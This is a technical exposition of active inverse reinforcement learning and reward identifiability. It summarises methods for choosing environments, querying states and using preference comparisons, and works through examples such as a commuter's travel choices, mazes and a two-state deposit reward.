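Their expert is entropy-regularised with a known noise level, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, with unknown weights $\theta$. (If every state-action pair has its own feature, this covers any reward $r(s,a)$.) Let $V_P^*(\theta)$ be the best return, including the entropy bonus, under dynamics $P$. Its first derivative with respect to a weight is the amount of that feature the expert expects to collect. The second derivatives therefore show how quickly the expert's behaviour changes as the reward changes. Villin and colleagues use the matrix of second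 derivatives, or *curvature*, as their measure of information:

$$\mathcal H_P(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V_P^*(\theta).$$

The information about a change to the reward in direction $v$ is $v^\top\mathcal H_P(\theta)\,v$. The learner needs fewer demonstrations when this value is larger.

The commuter's decision has only one step, so we can calculate the curvature by hand. For a change in the bus's reward alone, it is $p(1-p)/\lambda$, where $p$ is the share of trips by bus. On ordinary mornings the commuter takes the bus 4% of the time, which gives a curvature of 0.04. When the car is unavailable, the bus's share rises to 27% and the curvature to 0.20. The learner's estimate of the reward gap between the bicycle and the bus is typically off by 0.57 points after a hundred ordinary mornings, but by only 0.23 after a hundred mornings without the car. However, the learner gets no information about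 driving from the mornings without the car, because the curvature for the car's reward is then zero.

The directions in which an environment provides no information form a linear subspace, and the *identifiable subspace* is everything at right angles to it. On ordinary mornings the identifiable subspace has two dimensions, because the commuter's choices reveal all three rewards up to a constant. When the car is in the garage, it has one dimension, the difference between the rewards for the bicycle and the bus. Together, the identifiable subspaces of all the environments on the list span the part of the reward that the learner can hope to estimate.

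### Cycling through the list, then choosing

Information adds up over demonstrations. Let $\mathcal H_k$ be the sum of the curvatures of the environments used in the first $k$ rounds. The learner scores each environment by the largest ratio of new information to information it already has:

$$g_k(P)=\max_{v}\frac{v^\top\mathcal H_P\,v}{v^\top\mathcal H_k\,v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that the list can identify. It then requests a demonstration in the environment with the highest score.

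After a hundred ordinary mornings, another one scores 0.01, while a morning without the car scores 0.064. The learner therefore chooses a morning without the car. Each such morning lowers the score of the next, and after 85 of them the score falls below 0.01, so the learner chooses ordinary mornings again.

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, its loss from using the estimated reward in environment $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. This guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment where the learner has most left to learn, so a demonstration there improves both the learner's knowledge and the guarantee.

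However, the curvature depends on the true reward, which is unknown. If the learner's estimate wrongly implies that the commuter would never take the bus, its prediction of what a morning without the car would reveal will also be wrong. The method therefore begins with a *warm-up*, in which the learner uses each environment on the list in turn (round-robin). The proof requires the warm-up to continue until the estimate is accurate enough in every identifiable direction. In practice the learner has no way to detect that point, so in the main experiments Villin and colleagues gave a third of the budget to the warm-up.

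Suppose there are $n$ rounds with $m$ trajectories each, and the warm-up takes up at most half of them. The loss in every environment on the list is then at most of order

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}\right),$$

where $d_U$ is the number of dimensions that the list can identify, $d_\star$ is a related quantity that also grows with the randomness of the dynamics, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithms. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate, and if setting up an environment is costly, the learner can collect several trajectories each time, up to a limit.

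If most of the environments are redundant, the same analysis gives a bound for round-robin in which the number of environments replaces $d_U$. Active selection therefore has the better bound when there are more environments than identifiable dimensions. For example, if the list contained a hundred near-copies of one environment, round-robin would waste most of its queries on them.

### What the list leaves out

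For an environment $P$ that is not on the list, the bound has a second term:

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}\right)+O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\right).$$

Here $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in $P$ would respond to the parts of the reward that the list can't identify, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the weights. Villin and colleagues call the term a transfer bias. It doesn't contain $n$ or $m$, and neither more demonstrations nor a better selection rule can reduce it.

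If the car is in the garage on every morning the learner can arrange, the learner can estimate the gap between the bicycle and the bus to any precision, but not how often the commuter will drive once the car is back. The bias is zero if the learner only has to predict trips by bicycle and bus. Similarly, for an optimal agent in the corridor, the wall and the sticky floor establish only that $R(y)$ is between 0 and 10, which doesn't determine whether the agent would give up y for a 40% chance of reaching x.

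The only remedy is a different list of environments, which the learner may be able to plan in advance. Villin and colleagues point out that an environment's identifiable subspace doesn't depend on the true reward. The learner can compute it from the dynamics alone, by simulating an agent that acts at random, before asking the expert for a demonstration.

### Random problems

Villin and colleagues compared the rules on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each list had ten environments with deterministic outcomes, and the learner requested 100 demonstrations. They measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments with random outcomes and averaged the results over 20 runs. In the "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some environments resembled each other and others were unlike the rest. In the "uniformly diverse" lists, every pair was meant to differ by about the same amount.

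| Method | Worst loss ×100, arbitrarily diverse | Worst loss ×100, uniformly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 12.63 | 2.86 |
| Active after a warm-up | 13.63 | 2.93 |
| Chosen by regret | 16.52 | 3.32 |
| Round-robin | 19.59 | 3.15 |
| One fixed environment | 24.36 | 18.18 |

On the arbitrarily diverse lists, active selection reduced the worst loss by about a third compared with round-robin. It concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others, plus the most isolated one. On the uniformly diverse lists, its choices and results were close to those of round-robin, and choosing by regret did slightly worse than round-robin.

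The list of environments affected the loss more than the rule for choosing among them. Round-robin on a uniformly diverse list had a quarter of the loss of the best active method on an arbitrarily diverse one. The reason is unclear, but it can't be larger differences between environments, because the arbitrarily diverse lists were much more varied. Their second principal angle, used earlier to compare pairs of environments, averaged about 33 degrees, compared with 2 degrees for the uniformly diverse lists.

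The theorem probably doesn't explain the benefit of active selection here either. The reward had 100 unknown numbers and the list had only ten environments, so there were almost certainly more identifiable dimensions than environments. In that case, the bound for round-robin is the better of the two.

The warm-up didn't help either. On the environments in the arbitrarily diverse lists themselves, using a third of the budget for the warm-up increased the loss by about 15% compared with active selection from the start. Using the whole budget for it, which amounts to round-robin, roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it tends to begin with directions it hasn't covered yet.

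When all the environments on a list were equivalent, every method did about equally well. A learner could check for this before it starts by computing each environment's identifiable subspace from its dynamics. If the subspaces are the same, it may as well use whichever environment takes the fewest resources to run.

### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

Active selection helped most on a list of 100 small mazes, each with 49 squares and the same three goals. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100, one in each maze. In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from every goal, and the active rule often chose these mazes.

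Kleine Buening and colleagues write that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all" and count it as an advantage that their rule avoids them. If the agent can't reach a goal, the learner loses nothing by not knowing where the goals are, so the regret is close to zero.

Villin and colleagues attribute their result to how the agent behaves when it is shut in. If the squares it can reach are all worth the same, an entropy-regularised agent wanders among them at random. This wandering is evidence that it prefers none of them, since a preference would show up in its movements. Their learner did not start with the information that ordinary squares are worth nothing, and it had to estimate a separate reward for each of five actions in every square. A large part of its task was therefore to rule out rewards in most of the maze. A solvable maze provides less evidence for this because the agent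 heads for a goal and spends less time elsewhere.

So a learner can still get useful evidence from an unsolvable maze, at least if the agent is noisy. An optimal agent that is indifferent may do anything, including walking straight to one square and staying there, so its behaviour would be much weaker evidence. If the agent can't move at all, the learner would learn nothing about the squares, whether the agent is noisy or optimal.

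Once the learner has understood an agent's random behaviour, observing more of it is not useful. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with an earlier rule that does not account for this and selects states where the agent's actions are hardest to predict. The paper's method can in principle choose dynamics, but in the experiments it chose only each demonstration's starting state. One state was a "jail" that the agent could never leave, so all its actions there were equally good and it chose among them at random. The earlier rule started every demonstration in the jail, which provided no information about the unknown rewards.

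Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by choosing the demonstration with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. Villin and colleagues' rule has a similar effect because its denominator includes the information already collected. *AMBER*, by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, also uses information theory, but to generate new environments.

Adapting the choice of environments to the demonstrations was essential in the mazes. Villin and colleagues tested a version that fixes the whole sequence of environments in advance, calculating the curvature as if the reward were zero everywhere. It stayed competitive on the random problems but did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

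### Which experts the guarantee covers

None of the three papers tested the rules on people. Their experts were computer programs that followed the learner's behavioural model, or policies trained on the true reward. The first and third rules have been tried only on small problems with a finite number of states. Kleine Buening and colleagues went beyond such problems with their simulated robots, but without a guarantee.

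The theorem of Villin and colleagues also requires the correct features and noise level. They show that if the expert is slightly misspecified, meaning it behaves exactly like a softmax agent with a reward close to the true one, the bound on the learner's loss gains an extra term. This term is proportional to the expert's own loss under the true reward, and more demonstrations don't remove it.

Assuming the wrong noise level, for example, was harmless earlier because it only rescaled the reward and left the ranking of policies unchanged. Here it matters because the learner also plans with an entropy bonus, and a wrongly scaled reward gives that bonus too much or too little weight. The added loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error, so a small error in the noise level adds little loss.

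The theory doesn't cover optimal experts, because without noise the curvature no longer measures what their choices reveal. A learner can treat them as experts with very little noise, but the constants in the bounds then become very large. The extension to misspecified experts covers people like Alice, who puts off her paper every day, only if a single softmax reward explains what she does in every environment on the list. If none does, choosing the environments better won't correct the learner's model of her.

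## Asking for demonstrations within one environment

A learner that can't change the environment can still ask what the agent would do in a particular state, or ask for a demonstration that starts there. In the corridor z–y–x, for example, the record of an optimal agent that always starts at y gave no lower limit for $R(y)$. One question about z gives a lower limit of $-90$. The learner then knows the agent's whole policy, so no further question about the corridor would narrow the possible range of $R(y)$, which is $-90$ to 10.

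Noisy agents have the same limit. In the two-state example, an agent with the flat reward and one with the deposit reward both choose each action half the time, at A and at B. Suppose a learner considers both rewards possible and asks a million questions, picking each state in the light of the earlier answers. If it asks about states $s_1,s_2,\dots$ and the answers are $a_1,a_2,\dots$, Bayes' rule gives

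$$\frac{P(\text{flat}\mid\text{answers})}{P(\text{deposit}\mid\text{answers})}=\frac{P(\text{flat})}{P(\text{deposit})}\prod_i\frac{\pi_{\text{flat}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{deposit}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

Every factor in the product is 1, so the odds do not change. The same is true of any two rewards that produce the same policy, so the learner cannot determine the function $v$, whichever demonstrations it requests.

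Villin and colleagues say that a reward function can't be fully identified from one environment because of potential shaping and because of rewards in states that the agent never reaches. A learner that can choose where a demonstration starts can address the unreached states, but not potential shaping.

Questions can identify the true reward only if the full policy determines it. When it does, choosing the questions well can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has a known deadline and no final reward. Ten questions about its last decision at A would almost certainly distinguish the deposit reward from the flat one, but a million questions about earlier decisions would not.

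### Asking where the policy is least certain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active learning to IRL in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about the reward. One remains even if the learner knows the policy perfectly, so it doesn't depend on which states the learner asks about. The other exists because the learner doesn't yet know the policy in some states, and their method addresses only that one.

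It builds on Bayesian IRL. The learner starts with a prior distribution over rewards and assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the probability of that answer under that reward. There are usually too many candidates to list, so the learner samples rewards from the updated distribution, the posterior.

Each sampled reward implies a policy, and the learner asks about the state where these policies disagree most. To measure disagreement, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Let $\mu_{sa}(j)$ be the share of sampled rewards under which the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ falls in interval $j$. With $k$ actions, the score of a state is the average entropy

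$$\bar H(s)=-\frac1k\sum_a\sum_j\mu_{sa}(j)\log\mu_{sa}(j).$$

The jail from the previous section scores zero under this rule, because the candidates agree on the action probabilities there.

In one test, an agent moved left or right along 21 points between $-1$ and 1, and its reward fell quadratically with distance from a peak unknown to the learner. The learner began with the agent's actions near both ends, then asked for its actions at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. This was roughly a binary search, and it placed the peak between 0.1 and 0.2. The true peak was at 0.15. If the agent always chooses the best action, any peak between those two points leads to the same policy, so a fifth question could not have narrowed the range further.

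The reduction in questions depends on what the learner already knows about the reward. On a 15-by-15 grid where only the position of a single goal was unknown, the entropy rule reached the same error as random questions with about a third as many answers. On a 10-by-10 grid where every square could have any reward between 0 and 1, it had no clear advantage. Lopes and colleagues explain that unrestricted rewards can produce any policy, so the learner can infer little about other states from an answer in one state and has to ask about each state anyway.

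### Binary search over policies

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) turns the idea into a search with a guarantee. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards. If two candidates have the same optimal actions in every state, it drops one and adds its probability to the other. The learner then searches for a policy, having already chosen arbitrarily among the rewards that share it.

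In each state, the candidates vote for the actions they make optimal, with their probabilities as weights. The learner normally asks about the state where the vote is most evenly split. Candidates that disagree with the answer lose weight but stay on the list, because the answer may be a mistake. (If no vote is close, the learner looks for two similar states where the votes favour different actions and asks about one of them.)

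With $N$ candidates, the probability that the learner's favourite is wrong after $t$ questions is at most $N(1-\kappa)^t$. To bring it below $\delta$, the learner therefore needs at most about

$$\frac1\kappa\,\log\frac N\delta$$

questions. The rate $\kappa$ depends on how noisy the answers are and how well the available questions split the candidates. Suppose there are two actions, 10% of answers are wrong, and the learner cautiously assumes 25%. Then $\kappa$ is at most 0.1, and with 500 candidates the bound for 95% confidence is about 92 questions. Doubling the list adds only seven.

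In practice the search was faster. In a driving simulation with 16,875 states, the learner picked out the right reward from 500 candidates after about ten questions. In a maze of 900 squares with trap rooms it needed about 20, perhaps because many of the candidates there led to similar policies. But the true reward was always on the list, and nine reliable yes-or-no answers can single out one item in 500. Melo and Lopes expect only a negligible saving if the list contains every possible reward. The theorem also requires the candidates to relate the states to one another in a way that a list of every possible reward would not.

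### Asking where a mistake would cost most

A learner may not need the exact action probabilities to act well. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states. In the first, the learner knows which action is better but not whether the difference is 4 points or 6. In the second, it doesn't know which action is better. They calculate that the entropy rule would query the first state, even though the answer can't change what the learner does.

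The example needs a small correction. At the example's noise level, $\lambda=0.5$, the two predictions for the first state are 99.97% and 99.999%, so the original method would place them in the same interval unless it used thousands of intervals. The objection holds for a noisier agent. At $\lambda=4$ the predictions are 73% and 82%, and with ten intervals the learner asks about the wrong state.

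In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh choose questions by their expected effect on the learner's return. For each possible answer, the learner works out which policy it would switch to and how much better that policy would be than its current one. It averages these gains over the answers and asks the question with the highest expected gain.

They compared this rule with the entropy rule on a 21-by-21 grid with 2,500 candidate rewards, where the agent always started in a corner. The gain rule is optimal for choosing a single question, and its first question was the most useful at all four discount factors they tried. At $\gamma=0.2$, where only squares near the start matter, the entropy rule did about as well as random questions. At $\gamma=0.99$, the entropy rule was doing better than the gain rule by the fourth question, which can happen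 because neither rule accounts for later questions. The gain rule is slow because it requires replanning for every possible answer to every question. Melo and Lopes found that it took many times as much computation as their binary search on small random problems and gave slightly worse results.

A cheaper rule comes from Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner takes the most probable reward and plans the best policy for it. It then checks that policy against a sample of other rewards from the posterior:

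1. For each state $s$ and each sampled reward $R$, it computes the loss $V_R^*(s)-V_R^\pi(s)$ from following its policy $\pi$ instead of the best one.
2. For each state, it finds the loss that 95% of the samples stay below. This figure is called the *value at risk*.
3. It asks about the state with the highest value at risk, and stops once the highest value is below a chosen threshold.

Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of coloured squares. The policy is uncertain all along the right-hand edge, but the agent can't avoid a blue square from there, so it doesn't matter much how bad blue is. The entropy rule leads to two queries about that edge. The risk rule leads to one, followed by a query about a square next to a yellow one that the agent can avoid.

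They tested the rule on 8-by-8 grids whose rewards were weighted sums of 48 random features. It reduced the loss of the learned policy faster than the entropy rule or random questions did. In a separate grid with barriers, random questions needed on average about three and a half times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. They also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table. The robot could ask about any of 50 random arrangements of the objects, and asking about the riskiest one led to smaller placement errors than asking about a random one.

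The risk rule can choose badly because it adds up losses along the whole path. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, the first state offers actions worth 2 and $-2$, the second offers actions worth 10 and $-10$, and the learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With $\gamma=0.9$, the possible loss is $4+0.9\times20=22$ from the first state and 20 from the second, so the learner asks about the first. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the answer lowers its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second state would have lowered it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues still call the rule a strong option, and it did well in their experiments.

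The stopping threshold has a clear meaning only for the learner's policy in this environment. A learner choosing between the flat and deposit rewards could stop before asking for any demonstrations. Every policy is optimal under both rewards, so the learner's value at risk is zero, even though it may be wrong about the reward by 10 points.

### Information about the reward or about the policy

Information gain can serve either purpose, depending on what the learner wants information about. If it wants the reward itself, it scores a starting state $s_0$ by

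$$\mathbb E_{r}\,\mathbb E_{\tau\mid r}\left[\log p(\tau\mid r,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0)\right],$$

where $r$ comes from the posterior and $\tau$ is a demonstration that an agent with that reward might give. The score is high if the candidates disagree about which demonstrations are likely. If they all agree, it is zero.

The learner can use these scores to recognise ambiguity. If several rewards are still possible but no question in any state has a positive score, more data from this environment won't help. For example, if the flat and deposit rewards are equally likely, the learner has one bit of uncertainty, but every question scores zero.

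Bajgar and colleagues define a different target for a learner whose goal is a good policy. In each state, the learner's current choice is the action most likely to be optimal. Each alternative action is no better than that choice, better by less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, or better by at least that much. The learner requests the demonstration it expects to reveal the most about which of these is true across all states and actions. Once it is certain that its choices are optimal, further demonstrations add no information about this target.

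### A guaranteed minimum of information

A learner using this second criterion will provably finish with a policy that, according to its posterior, loses less than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Such a policy is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Earlier guarantees of this kind for active IRL assumed an expert that never makes mistakes, while Bajgar and colleagues allow a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known noise level.

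Suppose no policy meets the PAC condition yet, so the learner's policy loses at least $\varepsilon$ with probability more than $\delta$. If each of its choices lost at most $\Delta$, its total loss would be at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that loses at least $\varepsilon$ must therefore, in some state, choose an action at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With $n$ states, there is at least one particular state where this happens with probability at least $\delta/n$.

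The learner may also be right in that state. It chooses the action most likely to be optimal, and with $k$ actions, that action is optimal with probability at least $1/k$.

An expert would act differently in the two cases. If the learner's choice is optimal, the expert takes it at least as often as any alternative. If an alternative is better by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, the expert takes that alternative at least $e^{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\lambda}$ times as often as the learner's choice. Watching the expert in this state is therefore informative, and the expected gain is at least

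$$\frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\lambda}\right)^2}{4k^2(k-1)^3\,n}.$$

The learner's initial uncertainty about its choices is at most $n\,k(k-1)\log 3$. Dividing this by the minimum gain limits the expected number of questions to

$$\frac{4\log 3\;k^3(k-1)^4\,n^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/\lambda}\right)^2}.$$

The bound is useful for proving that the process ends, but much less useful for predicting how many questions it will take. For 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions. In an experiment on a 100-state grid with the same noise level, a variant of the method met the condition for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ within 50 questions.

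The bound shrinks as the expert makes fewer mistakes. Mistakes help show how strong a preference is, but a reliable expert is better when the goal is only to find the best action.

No similar guarantee is possible for the reward. The earlier proof works because a learner that might be making a serious mistake in how it acts can always find a state where the expert's behaviour would help reveal it. A learner that is wrong about the deposit still acts correctly in this environment, so the expert's demonstrations here cannot reveal the error.

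### When a good policy is enough

The two aims can favour different questions. A learner that needs only a good policy can stop asking once it knows that the car is the commuter's best option, but identifying the reward function also requires knowing how the bicycle compares with the bus.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the criteria on random grids, with 16 runs for each. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, the learner that sought a good policy had no loss by question 50. The learner that used information about the reward and the one that used value at risk still had some loss. The learner that sought a good policy weighted each state by how often it expected to visit it. Without those weights, it did about as well as the other two, so most of the benefit came from ignoring squares it was unlikely to visit.

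The difference largely disappeared on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere. Requesting demonstrations to learn the reward and requesting them to learn a good policy worked about equally well by both measures, and value at risk roughly matched them. If every square matters, learning what to do in each one also reveals much of the reward.

Seeking a good policy is therefore enough if the learner will act in the same environment, with the same options and starting states. If the city later bans cars, a learner that sought only a good policy may not know what to recommend, while one that sought the reward can predict that the commuter will mostly cycle. Neither learner can be sure its recommendations will remain good if the dynamics change. Even full knowledge of the policy doesn't distinguish the flat reward from the deposit reward, so the learner that sought the reward must still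 use its prior to choose between them.

### Exploring an environment the learner doesn't know

These methods assume that the learner knows the dynamics. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops that assumption. The learner starts every episode in the same state and has to reach a state before it can query the expert there. In each state it visits, it sees which action an optimal expert recommends and where its own action leads.

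The learner needs both kinds of information to interpret the advice. An expert who prefers treasure may still recommend the path to a carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that doesn't know how difficult the paths are could conclude that the expert prefers carrots.

In AceIRL, the learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and its uncertainty about the reward there falls with the square root of that count. In the simple version, the learner treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans its actions to collect as much of it as possible. The full version predicts how much uncertainty will remain after the next batch of episodes, and considers only policies that might still be optimal.

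The table shows how many samples the learner needed to bring its loss below 0.4 in two of the test environments, on a scale where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The figures are averages over 50 runs, with 50 episodes between updates.

| Method | Four paths | Double chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Simple AceIRL | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
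| Uniform sampling of any state on request | 1,900 | 1,980 |

In both environments, the learner needed many more samples when it had to travel to states than when it could sample them on request. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, AceIRL needs no more samples than uniform sampling on request, up to constant and logarithmic factors, but these factors can evidently be large. In small random problems, exploring carefully made almost no difference. The full method needed 21 samples and random exploration needed 22.

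Exploration removes the uncertainty about the dynamics and the expert's policy. The learner is then left with the feasible reward set, which still contains a free function of the state (one for each time step, in this setting). Lindner and colleagues therefore define success by comparing the estimated set with the true one. Every reward that truly fits must have a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal policy does nearly as well, and every estimated reward must have a similar counterpart among those that truly fit. The second requirement is weak. Every estimated reward meets it, because a reward of zero always fits an optimal expert and makes every policy equally good.

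### Larger problems

Most of these rules need a sample from the posterior, and the usual sampling methods are too slow for large environments. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to approximate the posterior over the optimal action values $Q^*$. They can then calculate the reward in one step by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from $Q^*$. Computing action values from rewards would require solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. The posterior for the free function still depends on the prior, so better questions won't correct an error in the prior about that function.

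Choosing good questions requires an accurate estimate of uncertainty. On 100 random 8-by-8 grids, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. Both methods were also used to choose up to 30 starting states for five-step demonstrations, based on information gain about the reward. The new method did almost as well as a slow but accurate sampling method, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten questions.

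Bajgar and colleagues also tried active learning in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states. The learner began with one full demonstration and chose further starting points from 100 candidate states, each time receiving ten steps of expert behaviour. Over ten runs, choosing by information gain about the reward and choosing by value at risk both did substantially better than choosing at random.

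## Asking for comparisons and other judgements

The flat reward and the deposit reward lead to the same behaviour in the two-state example, so no demonstration there can separate them. But if the agent is a person, the learner can ask for a judgement. Suppose it shows the person two one-step clips that begin at A, one of staying and one of switching to B, and asks which is better. Both clips are worth $-0.693$ under the flat reward, but under the deposit reward staying is worth $-0.693$ and switching is worth $-9.693$.

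A person who answers by the softmax rule with $\lambda=1$ picks each clip half the time under the flat reward, and picks "stay" with odds of about 8,000 to 1 under the deposit reward. Seven "stay" answers in a row therefore favour the deposit reward by 128 to 1, and a single "switch" answer favours the flat reward by about 4,000 to 1.

This works because the clip stops before the person gets the deposit back.

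### What each kind of judgement determines

Judgements are a different data source from behaviour, with an ambiguity of their own. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity several sources leave when data are unlimited. A *fragment* is any finite piece of a trajectory, and its return $G$ is its discounted sum of rewards. A noisy judge prefers fragment $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$ with probability

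$$\frac{\exp(G(\zeta_1)/\lambda)}{\exp(G(\zeta_1)/\lambda)+\exp(G(\zeta_2)/\lambda)},$$

where the learner knows $\lambda$. A noiseless judge always picks the fragment with the higher return.

| What the learner gets | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of fragments | Rewards of steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of steps that cannot happen |
| Exact returns of endless runs | Potential shaping that is zero at every starting state; steps the agent can never reach |
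| Noisy comparisons of endless runs | Potential shaping that is equal at all starting states; steps the agent can never reach |
| Choices between lotteries over endless runs | The same, and the scale of the reward |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale and the steps that cannot happen; in some environments much more |

Noisy comparisons of fragments give as much information about the reward function as the exact total reward of each fragment, because the frequency of each answer shows how much the two totals differ. They give more information than exact totals for whole runs, which don't show how the reward divides among the steps.

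Comparisons also remove the ambiguity caused by redistributing reward over next states. The commuter who gives an early bus 5 points and a late one $-5$ behaves like one who is indifferent, but a single comparison between a clip of an early bus and a clip of a late one distinguishes the two commuters.

As with behaviour, the learner has to make assumptions about steps that cannot happen, such as remaining at A after pressing switch, in case they become possible in a new environment.

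Skalse and colleagues warn that the result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also relies on very flexible questions, such as comparing a single step with nothing. If both clips always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any answers. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but not in one the agent can finish. With a reward of $-1$ per step, the agent should reach the goal as fast as it can, and with $+1$ per step it should never arrive.

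Even noiseless comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. A noiseless judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whatever the size of the win, but the gamble is the better action only if the win is worth more than 10. The learner could find out which action is better by asking the judge to compare the safe action with the gamble itself instead of its outcomes, as in the lotteries between the best and the worst state.

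### Long clips hide the difference

Potential shaping cancels along a trajectory except at its two ends. For a fragment of $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, shaping with potential $\Phi$ changes the return to

$$G'(\zeta)=G(\zeta)+\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If two clips start in the same state, the last term is the same for both and cancels. The rest depends only on where the clips end and shrinks with every step. In the two-state example, a clip that ends at B is worth $10\times0.9^n$ less under the deposit reward than one of the same length that ends at A. The difference is 9 points after one step, 3.5 after ten and 0.05 after fifty. With fifty-step clips, a judge with the deposit reward would prefer the clip that ends at A only 51.3% of the time, and the learner would need about 6,000 answers for this to differ from an even split by two standard errors.

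Every endless run from A is worth $-6.93$ under both rewards, so no number of comparisons between such runs can distinguish the two.

Comparing endless runs that start in different states can tell the deposit reward from the flat reward. Under the deposit reward, every run from B is worth 10 points more than every run from A, while under the flat reward all runs are worth the same. Asking the person where they would rather start would be enough. Behaviour doesn't reveal this preference because the agent doesn't choose its starting state.

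### If people count what comes next

All this assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it and ignore what follows. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips show two steps each, and the agent moves towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. The rewards in each clip add up to $-2$, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

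Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\zeta)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4.

If people judge this way, the deposit is again undetectable. The later payout makes up for the charge, so under either reward both one-step clips have zero regret and the person is indifferent between them. In general, shaping lowers $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ by the same amount $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the regret unchanged. Redistribution also leaves it unchanged, because $Q^*$ averages over next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that the differences $Q^*-V^*$ determine the reward to exactly the same extent as a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy does. So a learner can find out no more about the reward from such a person's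 comparisons than from watching a Boltzmann-rational agent.

Regret has an advantage if the aim is only to act well. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons by regret always determine the set of optimal policies, even without noise and with an unknown discount factor. In the gamble example, someone who judges by regret prefers a clip of the gamble whenever gambling is the better decision, even if the clip shows a loss. Knox and colleagues therefore call the regret model "identifiable", but they use the term for identifying the optimal policies, not the reward.

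Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better. They taught participants to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards given as dollar amounts, and then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model assigned a probability of roughly 57% to people's actual answers, and the sum of rewards assigned roughly 54%. When the researchers held the difference in rewards fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position.

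Neither model fits closely, and the result comes from one task in one grid. It is still fairly good evidence against the assumption that made the deposit visible, which is that people ignore what happens after the clip.

A learner may have the wrong model of how people judge without detecting the error. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by the sum of rewards. The learner then mistakes $Q^*-V^*$ for the reward. If the estimates are exact, this does no harm in the same environment, because $Q^*-V^*$ is the true reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. It also speeds up planning, since the action with the highest immediate learned reward is always optimal.

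In the two-state example, though, such a learner would infer that the reward is flat even if the person has the deposit reward. Its predictions would be wrong once A became inescapable.

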